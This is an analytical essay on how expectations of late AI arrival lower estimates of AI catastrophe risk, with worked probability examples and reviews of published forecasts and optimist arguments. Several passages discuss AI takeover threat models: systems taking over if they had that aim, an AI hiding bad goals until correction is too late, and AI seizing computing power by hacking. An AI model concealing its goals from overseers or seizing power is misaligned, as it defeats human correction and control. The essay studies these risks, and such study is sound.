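# How long AI timelines support optimism about controlling AI

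## Two reasons for expecting low AI risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) could one day become powerful enough to threaten humanity. People who worry about this mostly fear one of two disasters. Someone, such as a terrorist group, might use a very capable system to do enormous harm. Or the system itself might pursue goals that conflict with human survival, and people might be unable to stop it. In this report, *dangerous AI* means AI capable of causing either disaster. Neither has happened, so researchers and forecasters cannot estimate the probability from past cases. They have to use judgment, and their estimates differ widely.

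A person might expect low risk from AI for two reasons. *Timeline skepticism* is the view that dangerous AI is at least decades away, so a disaster is unlikely in the period that most forecasts cover. *Controllability optimism* is the view that people will probably be able to keep dangerous AI safe and under control, whenever it arrives. A person can hold both views.

Readers cannot tell from the estimate alone which belief produced it. Suppose Ana and Boris both put the chance of an AI catastrophe before 2100 at 1%. Ana thinks there is only a 2% chance that anyone builds dangerous AI by then, but a 50% chance of catastrophe if someone does. Boris thinks there is an 80% chance that someone builds it, but only a 1.25% chance that it would cause a catastrophe. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 1% in each case. If a laboratory announced tomorrow that it had built dangerous AI, and both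 believed it, Ana's estimate would rise to 50% and Boris's to 1.25%. Boris's new figure depends heavily on an assumption he may not hold, that catastrophe is equally likely whether dangerous AI arrives tomorrow or in 2090.

Boris has real counterparts. In their essay "AI is easy to control", Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose put the risk of human extinction from future AI at 1%, "a tail risk worth considering". (The figure appears in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a reply from a much more pessimistic critic.) Ana's counterparts are less exact. In *#200* of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, discusses a study that brought AI skeptics together with people who were alarmed about AI. The skeptics thought extinction by 2100 very unlikely, yet over the next thousand years they expected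 AI disasters almost as much as the alarmed group did. This struck Rodriguez, the host, because she had often heard people explain their calm with some version of "We will do AI safety properly", whereas these skeptics mainly thought that things would take longer to go wrong. Unlike Ana, though, most of them expected AI to outperform humans across nearly the whole economy before 2100. It therefore matters whether a forecast is about when AI will reach that level or when it will cause a disaster.

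### Timelines and milestones

A *timeline* is a person's probability distribution over when AI reaches a stated level of capability. Somebody might give human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 85% by 2100, which leaves 15% for later or never. In conversation, people usually give only the median ("my timeline is 2045"). This omits the 10% chance of arrival by 2030, the case with the least time to prepare.

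A forecast's *milestone* is the level of capability it predicts, and changing the milestone can move the date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organization RAND, cites a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Part of this 69-year difference makes sense, since automating all labor requires businesses to adopt the machines as well as engineers to build them. But framing the same milestone differently also shifts the answers by ten to fifteen years. Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, since Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often still disagree about both timelines and risk.

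Three milestones matter most for the question of control. The most familiar is *human-level AI*, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *Automated AI research* is narrower and may come first. It matters because AI that can improve AI might bring later milestones sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define a "superhuman AI researcher" as AI so capable that an AI company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI alone than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They now expect this in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows progress.

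The remaining milestone is *AI that outweighs human power*. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, sets out a scale for it based on what would happen to a sector's output if every human worker were removed. Farm output today would fall to zero, because tractors and combine harvesters do not run a farm by themselves. At *adequacy*, machines can just about keep producing on their own. At *parity*, losing the machines would hurt output more than losing the people. At *supremacy*, output would go up without the people, as in chess, where a human partner now hinders a computer. The same scale can be applied to the production of AI itself, including chips, factories, power plants and everything else in the chain. By the time AI reaches supremacy there, every country depends on a fully automated military, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they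 had that aim. This is a long way past the automation of research, and a person could expect automated research in three years and supremacy in thirty. Cotra warns that for people with timelines of a few years, a change in the definition of powerful AI can easily double or triple the median forecast.

AI will surely be dangerous by the time it achieves supremacy in production, but the danger could start much earlier. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes several events that people may mean when they talk about timelines, including the arrival of some capability, the point of no return (after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome), visible takeover by AI, and the death of everyone. Anyone preparing to control AI needs to be ready by the point of no return at the latest, and that point may not be obvious from the outside. Surveys mostly ask about capability,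 so a survey date for human-level AI only roughly approximates the date that matters and could be too early or too late.

### What the percentages measure

Risk estimates have the same problem with definitions. *Extinction* means that no humans are left. *Existential catastrophe* also includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose the ability to shape what happens to them. Forecasters also ask about the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, which would be the worst event in recorded history but one humanity could recover from. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" in the popular term "P(doom)" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilization, and that there is no standard method for calculating its probability. Each person's figure already reflects their beliefs about timelines, how hard it is to make AI safe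 and how well governments will cope.

The choice of outcome affects both the estimates of risk and how much forecasters disagree. Karger's institute ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 that included superforecasters. A *superforecaster* is a generalist with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve within two years. That record is real evidence of good judgment, but it doesn't test forecasts as far ahead as 2100. Rodriguez and Harris report that the superforecasters put human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 1% and the death of a tenth of humanity at 9%, while experts put them at 6% and 20%. The superforecasters' estimate for mass death was therefore nine times their estimate for extinction. The experts' estimate was six times the superforecasters' for extinction, but only about twice theirs for mass death.

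The end date also matters, especially for somebody like Ana. Her 1% covers the years to 2100. If she thinks dangerous AI will probably arrive in the following century, she could give 30% or 40% for the years to 2200 without changing her mind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that a single extinction probability is informative only when its time horizon, its assumptions about how people deploy AI, its evidence and its definition of the outcome are all clear. Few of the percentages in public debate come with all four.

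### Alignment and control

Boris could be confident because he expects AI systems to be aligned or because he expects people to be able to control them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines *alignment* as the propensity of an AI system to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. *Control* is the ability to influence a system's behavior in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it when it acts in unwanted ways. An aligned system would behave well even with nobody watching, while a system with bad goals might still do no harm if people notice in time and can switch it off.

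In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control more broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They complain that even writers who discuss loss of control at length rarely say what control is. Under their definition, people could lose control if disruption deprived them of things they care about, such as a dependable food supply, even if no AI system gained control of anything. Controllability optimists usually mean only that people can direct and stop particular systems. Even if they are right about that, humanity could still lose control in the broader sense.

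### Staying weak or staying safe

*AI Survival Stories*, a paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, offers a way to distinguish the two kinds of optimism. It starts from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false, and the paper describes two ways each could be false.

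The first premise fails if AI stays weak. In a *technical plateau*, scientific barriers stop AI from ever becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity. In a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans the research that would make it that powerful. The second premise fails if AI becomes extremely powerful and humanity survives anyway. In the *alignment* story, the systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity. The systems don't have to be benevolent, since indifference would be enough. In the *oversight* story, some systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

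Each story faces a difficulty. The paper argues that a technical plateau is doubtful because larger computing budgets have brought steady gains and AI may come to improve AI. It adds that even human-level systems might be a threat if millions of them ran much of the economy and its weapons. A ban has to hold even though each rival gains by breaking it. Alignment has to survive competition for scarce resources, and human attempts to control AI could give it a reason for conflict. Oversight relies on people and off switches that can fail, so small risks add up over time.

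They add up a great deal here, because the paper's horizon is a few thousand years. For that reason, timeline skepticism fits the scheme less neatly than it first seems to. A technical plateau means that dangerous AI never arrives, whereas a timeline skeptic may only think it will arrive late. In a forecast that ends in 2100, an arrival in 2150 looks the same as a plateau. Over a few thousand years it does not, and humanity's survival still depends on a ban, alignment or oversight. Cappelen and colleagues make a similar remark about the familiar doubts over scaling up language models, which they think may matter more for the next few decades than for the next few millennia. Most people's risk estimates, though, mainly concern the next few decades.

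The authors treat the four stories as layers of protection. Humanity is destroyed only if every layer fails, so the probability of destruction is the product of four failure probabilities, each conditional on the failure of the layers before it. They calculate this probability for five imaginary people. The "strong optimist" gives every layer a 90% chance of holding, the "moderate optimist" 50% and the "pessimist" 10%. Two "fans" have a favorite layer. The middle column below gives the results. The right-hand column leaves out the technical plateau, as if each person had just learned that dangerous AI is coming.

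| Imaginary forecaster | Destruction, four layers | Destruction, no technical plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Moderate optimist | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| Alignment fan | 21.6% | 24% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 47.9% | 50.4% |
| Pessimist | 65.6% | 72.9% |

The strong optimist's risk rises tenfold and the pessimist's by about a ninth, because the pessimist had little confidence in a plateau to begin with. These numbers are only illustrative, but the paper concludes from the method that the strong optimist is unreasonably confident and that the risk is at least about 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance needs at least 75% confidence in alignment or oversight to keep the risk at or below 5%. If that person stopped believing in plateaus, the risk would be 25%.

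But the right-hand column assumes that removing one layer leaves the other three unchanged. The paper's probabilities for alignment and oversight are conditional on AI becoming extremely powerful, but not on when that happens. It could happen in 2028 or in 2128, and a person might reasonably give alignment very different odds in the two cases.

A third forecaster, Carla, holds both Ana's belief and Boris's. She thinks dangerous AI is unlikely before 2070. She also thinks people will probably have it under control when it comes, citing the forty-odd years of research, regulation and practice they will have had by then. If new evidence persuaded her that it was coming in 2028, she would have to give up the first belief. How much of her confidence in the second would remain?

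## How expected preparation time lowers a risk estimate

To find out how much of Carla's confidence would remain, split the future into periods. For each period, take the probability that dangerous AI arrives then, and multiply it by the *conditional risk*, which is the probability of catastrophe given that dangerous AI arrives in that period. Adding up the results for every period before the forecast's end date gives the total risk:

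> R = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ

Here p₁ is the probability that dangerous AI arrives in the earliest period, r₁ is the conditional risk for that period, and so on. R is the risk by the end date. Optimists and pessimists can both accept this formula because it is a rule of probability. It requires only that the periods don't overlap and that an AI catastrophe can't happen before dangerous AI exists.

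Suppose Carla fills in the formula as follows. (Her numbers are imaginary, as are those of the other forecasters known only by a first name.)

| Dangerous AI arrives | Probability of arrival | Conditional risk | Contribution to risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2040 | 10% | 10% | 1.0% |
| 2040–2100 | 60% | 1% | 0.6% |
| After 2100 | 30% | not needed | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 1.6% |

More than half of Carla's risk estimate comes from the years before 2040, although she thinks dangerous AI has only a 10% chance of arriving by then.

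Suppose new evidence persuades Carla that AI is moving faster. She now puts arrival before 2040 at 60%, arrival between 2040 and 2100 at 35%, and later arrival at 5%. She doesn't change her mind about how dangerous AI would be in any given period. Her risk by 2100 is now 6.35%, four times what it was. For someone with a conditional risk of 1% in every period, the same change in dates would raise the estimate only from 0.7% to 0.95%. Both people looked optimistic at first, but Carla's optimism depended on her *expected preparation time*, the years she expected to pass before the arrival of AI that could escape human control.

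Even this understates how much the dates matter to Carla, because her earliest period treats 2028 and 2039 alike. Suppose her original 10% consisted of a 1% chance of arrival before 2030, with a conditional risk of 28%, and a 9% chance of arrival in the 2030s, with a conditional risk of 8%. The average conditional risk is still 10%, so her original total is still 1.6%. But if her new 60% consists of 20% before 2030 and 40% in the 2030s, her total is 9.15%, not 6.35%. If she became sure that dangerous AI would arrive in 2028, her total would be 28%. Her confidence in control would have dropped from 99% to 72%, so she would still expect people to succeed, but few would call a 28% chance of catastrophe low.

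Real estimates often use much wider periods than these. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, for example, recommends breaking the risk into three factors: the chance of an AGI-related catastrophe given AGI by 2070, the chance that such a catastrophe involves loss of control, and the chance that humanity can't recover. This is a sensible way to find out where people disagree, since research might lower one factor and good government another. But "AGI by 2070" covers arrival next year as well as in 2069. A person who thinks preparation time matters a lot has to average over very different situations, and the average will change whenever their timeline does.

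### Three ways a late date can lower the estimate

Carla's long AI timelines could lower her risk estimate in three ways, which have quite different implications for what she should think if AI comes early.

The *cut-off effect* is the fall in a risk estimate that occurs only because dangerous AI is expected after the forecast's end date, as in Ana's case. Asking someone for their estimate with no end date shows how much of their optimism comes from this effect. If Carla would also give a conditional risk of 1% for arrival after 2100, removing the end date raises her original estimate from 1.6% to 1.9% and her estimate with the faster dates from 6.35% to 6.4%. The gap between the two shrinks only from 4.75 to 4.5 points, so the cut-off explains little of it. Without an end date, the person with a flat 1% risk gets exactly 1% with either set of dates, so the dates affected that person's estimate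 only through the cut-off.

A risk estimate's end date can also exclude danger that comes after AI has arrived. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats the risk of catastrophe as a *hazard*, the monthly rate at which catastrophe would occur, given that it hasn't happened yet. A monthly hazard of 0.01 adds up to 0.12 over a year, which makes the probability of catastrophe within the year 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. Part of the hazard is present whenever an AI model of a given capability exists, because the longer people use it, the more chances it has to do something disastrous.

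If this is right, late arrival lowers the conditional risk even if nobody prepares. For example, suppose dangerous AI brings a constant hazard of 0.1% a year once it arrives. The total risk by 2100 is then 6.8% if it arrives in 2030, with 70 years of exposure, but 1% if it arrives in 2090, with ten. A forecaster who gave these two figures would seem to think that sixty years of preparation help a great deal, even if they think preparation does nothing. It is therefore better to ask about the same length of time after each arrival date, such as fifty years.

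An estimate that stops at a given date can leave out much of the risk that forecasters see after it, as with the skeptics Karger discussed on the 80,000 Hours podcast. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, gave a median probability of 0.12% to an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The median for the eleven concerned participants was 20%. When the forecasters considered a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, major declines in population and very low well-being, the medians were 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group.

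The skeptics' figure is 250 times higher on the longer and broader question. The later end date can't be assumed to explain the whole difference, because the definition of a bad outcome also changed. Rosenberg and colleagues say that the skeptics spread their probability more evenly over the thousand years, whereas the concerned group concentrated theirs before 2100. But spreading 30% evenly would still put about 2.3% before 2100, almost twenty times the skeptics' 0.12%. So the skeptics think either that most of the bad outcomes would fall short of existential catastrophe, or that this century is a good deal safer than later ones, or both.

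Late dates can also lower an estimate through the *preparation effect*, the fall in conditional risk that comes from having more time to prepare. Carla has this effect in mind when she cites forty years of research, regulation and practice, as do many pessimists when they ask for delay. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on a proposal by the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. The group doesn't think people can prevent superintelligence, but it thinks they can slow it down enough for the world to be ready.

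The remaining possibility is a *shared cause*. Elena gives the same numbers as Carla, but for a different reason. She thinks today's AI methods are weak, so progress will be slow and the systems they eventually produce will be clumsy and easy to contain. Early arrival would show her she was wrong about the methods, so she gives it a conditional risk of 10%. She doesn't think the years themselves improve safety.

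Carla and Elena give the same answers about conditional risk, but asking about a delay unrelated to the quality of AI methods can distinguish them. Suppose a war destroyed most of the world's advanced chip factories and set AI back twenty years, while safety researchers carried on working. Carla should say that this makes a catastrophe less likely once dangerous AI arrives, while Elena should say that it makes no difference. Or suppose dangerous AI arrived early only because governments spent ten times as much on the same methods. Carla would worry because she had lost preparation time, but Elena would still expect the systems to be easy to contain, as long as she still thought the methods were weak.

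The difference matters a lot for policy because a conditional risk includes everything a person would infer from learning the date, including things that would stay the same if a government changed the date. If Elena is right, a ten-year pause would not make the world safer, even though her conditional risk is ten times lower for late arrival than for early arrival.

Most people's views probably involve both preparation and shared causes. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a rough research note, concludes that AI takeover is probably less likely if AI research becomes fully automated later. Some of its reasons are clearly about preparation, such as more money and researchers, more scientific knowledge, and more time for institutions to notice the problem. It also argues that a later *takeoff*, the rapid improvement that might follow automated research, would probably be slower.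 According to the note, the best ways to prevent a takeover use weaker, trusted AI systems to train, monitor and restrain stronger ones. These methods work less well if the stronger systems improve very quickly.

Slow takeoff is at least partly a shared cause. If AI research is hard, AI will take a long time to reach the stage where it can do the research, and it may then improve slowly for the same reason. Holding up an easy technology for ten years would not make it hard, and the takeoff could be just as fast when it came. (Shared causes can also favor early arrival, since the note suggests that today's systems might be unusually safe because they learn from human writing.)

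### Dividing a disagreement between dates and danger

It is difficult to say how much of the disagreement about AI risk is really timeline skepticism. A comparison between Carla and Dmitri, who is much more worried, shows why. Dmitri holds the faster dates, with a 60% chance of arrival before 2040 and a 35% chance for 2040–2100. His conditional risks for those periods are 40% and 20%, which give a total risk of 31%. Carla's original total was 1.6%, so the gap between them is 29.4 points.

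One way to measure how much dates contribute to the gap between Carla's and Dmitri's risk estimates is to replace Carla's dates with Dmitri's and see how much of the gap disappears. It is equally reasonable to replace her conditional risks first. The table shows the total risk for each combination of dates and conditional risks.

| | Carla's conditional risks (10%, 1%) | Dmitri's conditional risks (40%, 20%) |
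|---|---|---|
| Carla's dates | 1.6% | 16% |
| Dmitri's dates | 6.35% | 31% |

Dates explain about 16% of the gap if Carla adopts Dmitri's dates first and 51% if she adopts his conditional risks first, and both calculations are correct. In the first case, the dates raise her estimate by 4.75 points. In the second, the conditional risks raise it from 1.6% to 16%, and the dates then add the other 15 points.

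The answers differ because the formula multiplies dates by danger. Earlier arrival adds little risk if AI will probably be safe, and a lot if it probably won't be. So 10.25 points of the gap exist only because Carla and Dmitri disagree about both dates and danger, and those points can't be assigned to either disagreement alone. Splitting them equally would attribute about a third of the total gap to dates, but that split would only be a convention.

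The effect of the order depends on how we measure the gap between the two estimates. Dmitri's estimate is about 19 times Carla's. If she adopts his dates first, her risk is multiplied by 4, but if she adopts them after his conditional risks, it is multiplied by only 1.9. The dates therefore look more important when she adopts them first, unless we measure the gap in percentage points, in which case they look more important when she adopts them last.

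If Carla accepted Dmitri's dates and changed nothing else, her estimate would rise by 4.75 points. Dmitri's would fall by 15 points if he accepted only Carla's dates. His estimate is more sensitive to the dates, although Carla is the one whose optimism seems to rest on them. This helps explain why some of the people most worried about AI put so much effort into slowing it down, since their estimates are higher and extra time can remove more of the risk.

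The choice of milestone creates another difficulty. Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups about "powerful AI", which they defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. If we put this milestone into the formula, the probability of arrival by 2100 explains practically none of the gap. The skeptics' conditional risk is about 0.13% and the concerned group's is about 23%. (This is only rough, because dividing one group's median by another median need not give any real person's view.)

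Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the future. The skeptics' median was 2450 and the concerned group's was 2045. With this milestone, the skeptics put less than a 50% chance on arrival by 2100, and the dates look very important. Both calculations use the same forecasts of catastrophe. They differ only in whether the centuries between powerful AI and the displacement of humans count as part of the wait for dangerous AI or as a period in which people successfully live with it. Anyone who says that the skeptics simply have long timelines is using the displacement milestone, perhaps without realizing it.

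### Published estimates of what extra time is worth

Carla's conditional risk falls from 10% to 1% between two periods whose midpoints are about 37 years apart. If the risk falls at a steady rate, it shrinks by about 6% of its current value each year. Nobody has measured how quickly preparation reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe, and doing so would require observing many civilizations. But several people have published guesses that can be compared with this rate.

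Some of the most specific estimates come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses to set up a model of agreements to restrain AI. In the example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% probability of catastrophe. The probability falls to about 40% if outside assessors estimate the risk from each company and the government caps it. *Agreements Have a Clock* fits its own model by assuming that a twelve-month pause would achieve the same reduction. It describes these numbers as judgments about a scenario and also considers a lower starting risk of 25%.

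The fall in risk from 75% to 40% corresponds to a fall in hazard from 1.39 to 0.51, or about 63%. Cutting the hazard by the same proportion would lower a 25% risk to about 10%. The regime would therefore lower the estimate by 35 percentage points for someone who starts at 75% and by 15 for someone who starts at 25%, even if they agreed completely about how well it works. Carla and Dmitri differed in the same way. An optimist who expects little benefit from a pause may still think preparation is useful, but see less risk for it to remove.

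Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has also estimated the effect of a much longer delay. His team's "Plan A" would be a verified deal between the United States and China to ban rapid, AI-driven improvement of AI, so that superintelligence arrives around 2040 rather than within a few years. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with him, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%. In the present race, he thinks humans are more likely than not to lose control. If we take "more likely than not" to mean 50% and treat loss of control and total catastrophe as equally bad, the risk falls by about 11% a year over ten years. So Kokotajlo, although a pessimist, expects each extra year to help almost twice as much as Carla expects.

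But Plan A involves much more than waiting. Companies would have to publish their research methods. Around the middle of the 2030s, development would pause once AI was about as capable as top human experts, and huge numbers of these systems would work on alignment under close supervision. Kokotajlo says that even a decade probably wouldn't be enough with only human researchers. He also thinks three months would very likely not be enough with AI's help, partly because an AI system with bad goals might hide them until it was too late to correct them. His 15% estimate assumes that governments and companies would use the decade extremely well.

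Kokotajlo's team gives Plan A, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening. The formula for dates also works for policies. With a 20% chance of Plan A, a 15% risk under it and a 50% risk otherwise, the overall risk is 43%. Kokotajlo can believe that time is enormously valuable and still have a high estimate, because he doesn't expect to get the time. Preparation lowers a person's risk estimate only if they think it will probably happen.

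The timing of the extra years may also matter. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) models a risk of catastrophe that falls as safety work advances, at a rate that changes over time. Before AGI exists, safety researchers can study only its weaker predecessors, so progress is moderate. Once AGI exists but before anyone deploys it widely, they can experiment on the real system and use it to help with the research. Bostrom assumes that this allows very rapid progress for a few weeks or months and fast progress for about another year. Progress then returns to roughly the earlier rate for several years and finally becomes very slow as the easier problems run out.

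If Bostrom is right, the number of years before AGI arrives isn't a very good measure of preparation. Suppose the risk would be 20% if AGI arrived today with no pause, that it falls by 5% of its value in each year before AGI, and that a one-year pause at the end would halve it. Twenty years with no pause would bring the risk down to 7.2%, and five years followed by the pause would bring it down to 7.7%. Someone with short timelines who expects a pause might reasonably be as optimistic as someone with long timelines who expects none. These rates are made up, though, and Bostrom's faster rates for the final stage are also assumptions, for which he gives plausible reasons but no data.

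Preparation might not lower risk gradually. In his 2023 essay *We're not ready*, Holden Karnofsky argued that adequate protection would need huge advances on several fronts, including information security that could take years to build and alignment breakthroughs whose timing nobody could predict. He saw no realistic chance of having all this in place if transformative AI came within a few years, and thought that even decades might or might not be enough. On this view, conditional risk could stay high for a long time and then drop sharply once the last essential piece was in place. Five extra years would lower the risk very little if they ended before that point. A steady 6% a year would then be a misleading average, and Carla would need to explain why she expects the drop to come before 2070.

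Few published estimates give a separate risk for each of several AI arrival dates. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* does so for some dangers other than AI takeover, assuming no takeover happens. Its two forecasters, Mia and Will, consider fully automated AI research arriving in 2027, 2035 or 2045. For these dates, Mia puts the risk of an extreme concentration of power over roughly the following century at 24%, 20% and 25%, and Will puts it at about 20%, 13.5% and 20%. For other catastrophes, mainly war and biological weapons, Mia's estimate rises from 3% to 4% to 5%, and Will's from 1.5% to 3% to 4.5%. Mia calls several of her figures "illegible guesses", so the exact values don't mean much, but neither forecaster thinks every danger shrinks as AI takes longer to arrive. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander likewise expects a long enough delay to raise other risks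 by as much as it lowers the risk from AI.

The note gives no figures for takeover risk by date, only the judgment that the risk is quite likely lower if AI comes later. The largest numerical reductions come from the AI Futures Project, and they depend on deliberate restraint by governments and companies that recognize the danger and are trying hard to deal with it. Carla expects her forty years to come from slow technical progress. In that case there might be no emergency to make anyone work on the problem, and each year could easily reduce the risk less than a year of Plan A would.

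## The argument that slow progress leaves time to learn control

Carla expects people to have AI under control in 2070 because she thinks they will have spent forty-odd years living with weaker AI systems, finding out how those systems go wrong and fixing them. Engineers made most dangerous machines safe this way. The builders of the first steamboats, cars and airliners didn't foresee everything that could go wrong, and a lot of people died, but later builders learned from the accidents and made much safer machines.

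This argument is attractive partly because it doesn't require anyone to solve the problem in advance. Researchers today have to guess what a far more capable system will be like, whereas researchers in 2069 could experiment on something close to it. So Carla can admit that nobody yet knows how to control such a system and still expect people to succeed.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) argued in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* that superintelligent machines would not take people by surprise. Long before anyone built an evil one that wanted to get rid of humanity, people would have dealt with less intelligent, less belligerent machines, and before those, with merely annoying ones. He also expected all this to happen slowly. In a passage in the Decision Management Community's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, he says that new robots and AI systems nearly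 always take "far, far, longer" to come into wide use than even specialists expect.

Written out, the argument has five premises. The word in brackets shows whether each is mainly about time or about control.

1. AI that could threaten humanity is decades away. (Time)
2. Before it arrives, weaker AI systems will fail in ways that people can see. (Control)
3. Researchers, companies and governments will act on those failures. (Control)
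4. What they learn will also work on stronger systems. (Control)
5. Nothing else will get so much worse in the meantime that it cancels the benefit. (Time)

If all five are true, people will probably be able to control dangerous AI when it comes.

The premises about control also require time, but at a particular point. A *warning event* is a visible AI failure, short of catastrophe, that could prompt people to act. People can learn from warning events only between the first serious ones and the arrival of dangerous AI. If AI is harmless until 2069 and dangerous in 2070, Carla's forty-odd years include only one year for this learning. If the warnings began in 2026 and dangerous AI comes in 2036, people have ten years to learn, even though the timeline is much shorter.

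Carla could find every premise plausible and still have a fairly weak argument. Suppose she gives each one an 80% chance of being true, assuming that those before it are true. The chance that all five are true is then about 33%. This doesn't put the risk of catastrophe at 67%, since things might go well for some other reason. For example, engineers might build controllability into AI systems from the start, as the AI researcher Yann LeCun expects, but Carla would have to argue for that separately.

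### Far away or merely gradual

Optimists don't all rely on the same premises, and some have changed theirs. Andrew Ng, who helped found the research team Google Brain, said in 2015 that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. His comparison relies entirely on the problem being far off. Nobody can do anything useful about crowding on Mars because nobody has landed there, but that wouldn't help the people who eventually faced the problem.

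In late 2023, Ng made a different argument in a written statement for a US Senate forum on AI. Early aircraft killed many people, he pointed out, but engineers and regulators learned from the accidents, and most passengers now board a plane without fearing for their lives. Pilots still can't fully control an aircraft in turbulence, so he thought a technology could be safe without perfect control. He believed people were learning to control AI in the same way. Unlike his Mars comparison, this argument would still have some force if Ng became convinced that dangerous AI was five years away.

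The research group AI Impacts found a similar emphasis when it interviewed a few people who expected AI to be safe by default, including the AI researchers Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah and Adam Gleave and the economist Robin Hanson. Asya Bergal wrote in a 2020 summary that their relative optimism often came from a belief that AGI would develop gradually and that people would fix problems as they found them. Shah put the chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe at about 90%, even without extra effort from people who focus on the long-term future. He said several of his reasons would be quite weak if AI's abilities jumped suddenly.

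AI Impacts interviewed only a handful of people, chosen because they were optimistic, so the interviews can't show how common each reason is among researchers. They do show that "gradual" and "far away" are separate beliefs. AI might pass through every intermediate stage but stay at each for only a month. People would then see plenty of warning events but have very little time to respond to any of them.

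### Capable systems and powerful systems

The most developed version of the argument is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It hardly mentions when AI might become dangerously capable. By "normal," Narayanan and Kapoor mean that AI is a tool that people can and should remain in control of, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They still consider AI important, and compare it with electricity and the internet.

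Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three stages in a technology's progress. *Invention* is the development of new methods, such as large language models. *Innovation*, or application, is the development of products that use those methods. *Diffusion* is the spread of those products through society, which may require companies to reorganize and governments to change the law. A company might invent a better language model in a few months, spend two years turning it into a reliable tool for hospitals, and then wait another ten while hospitals work out how to use it.

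Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence for slow diffusion includes the electrification of factories. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power did little for productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor also compiled a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most of these still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also cite a study that found 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

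Slow diffusion matters for control because of how Narayanan and Kapoor think a catastrophe would happen. Greater capability might give AI systems more *power*, meaning the ability to change their environment, and greater power might then lead to a loss of control. People who fear superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can keep very capable systems from gaining power, so they want to make sure powerful systems have the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely but think people can decide how much power to hand over. They are much less hopeful about alignment as a defense.

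Calling them timeline skeptics without naming the milestone would therefore be misleading. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they wrote that they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, and that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt their view. In their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think slow human and organizational change will hold back the transformation of society. Like the skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, they expect a long period in which AI is very capable and humans are still in charge.

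Narayanan and Kapoor replace the premise that dangerous capability is decades away with the premise that people will take decades to give AI dangerous amounts of power. This is an improvement in one respect, because the release of a better model doesn't undermine their confidence. But the new premise is plausible only if AI systems can't get power unless people give it to them. A system that can break into computers could take some for itself without waiting for institutions such as hospitals to retrain their staff.

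Armies might also hand power to AI much faster than hospitals do. A government that expects its rivals to automate their weapons has a strong reason to automate its own before the systems are reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because, they say, it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics. That is a reasonable limit for an essay, but military AI is one of the likelier routes to a catastrophe.

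A reply called *AI is not normal technology* makes a more general objection. It grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Electricity took decades to transform factories, but it could not improve itself during that time, as AI might.

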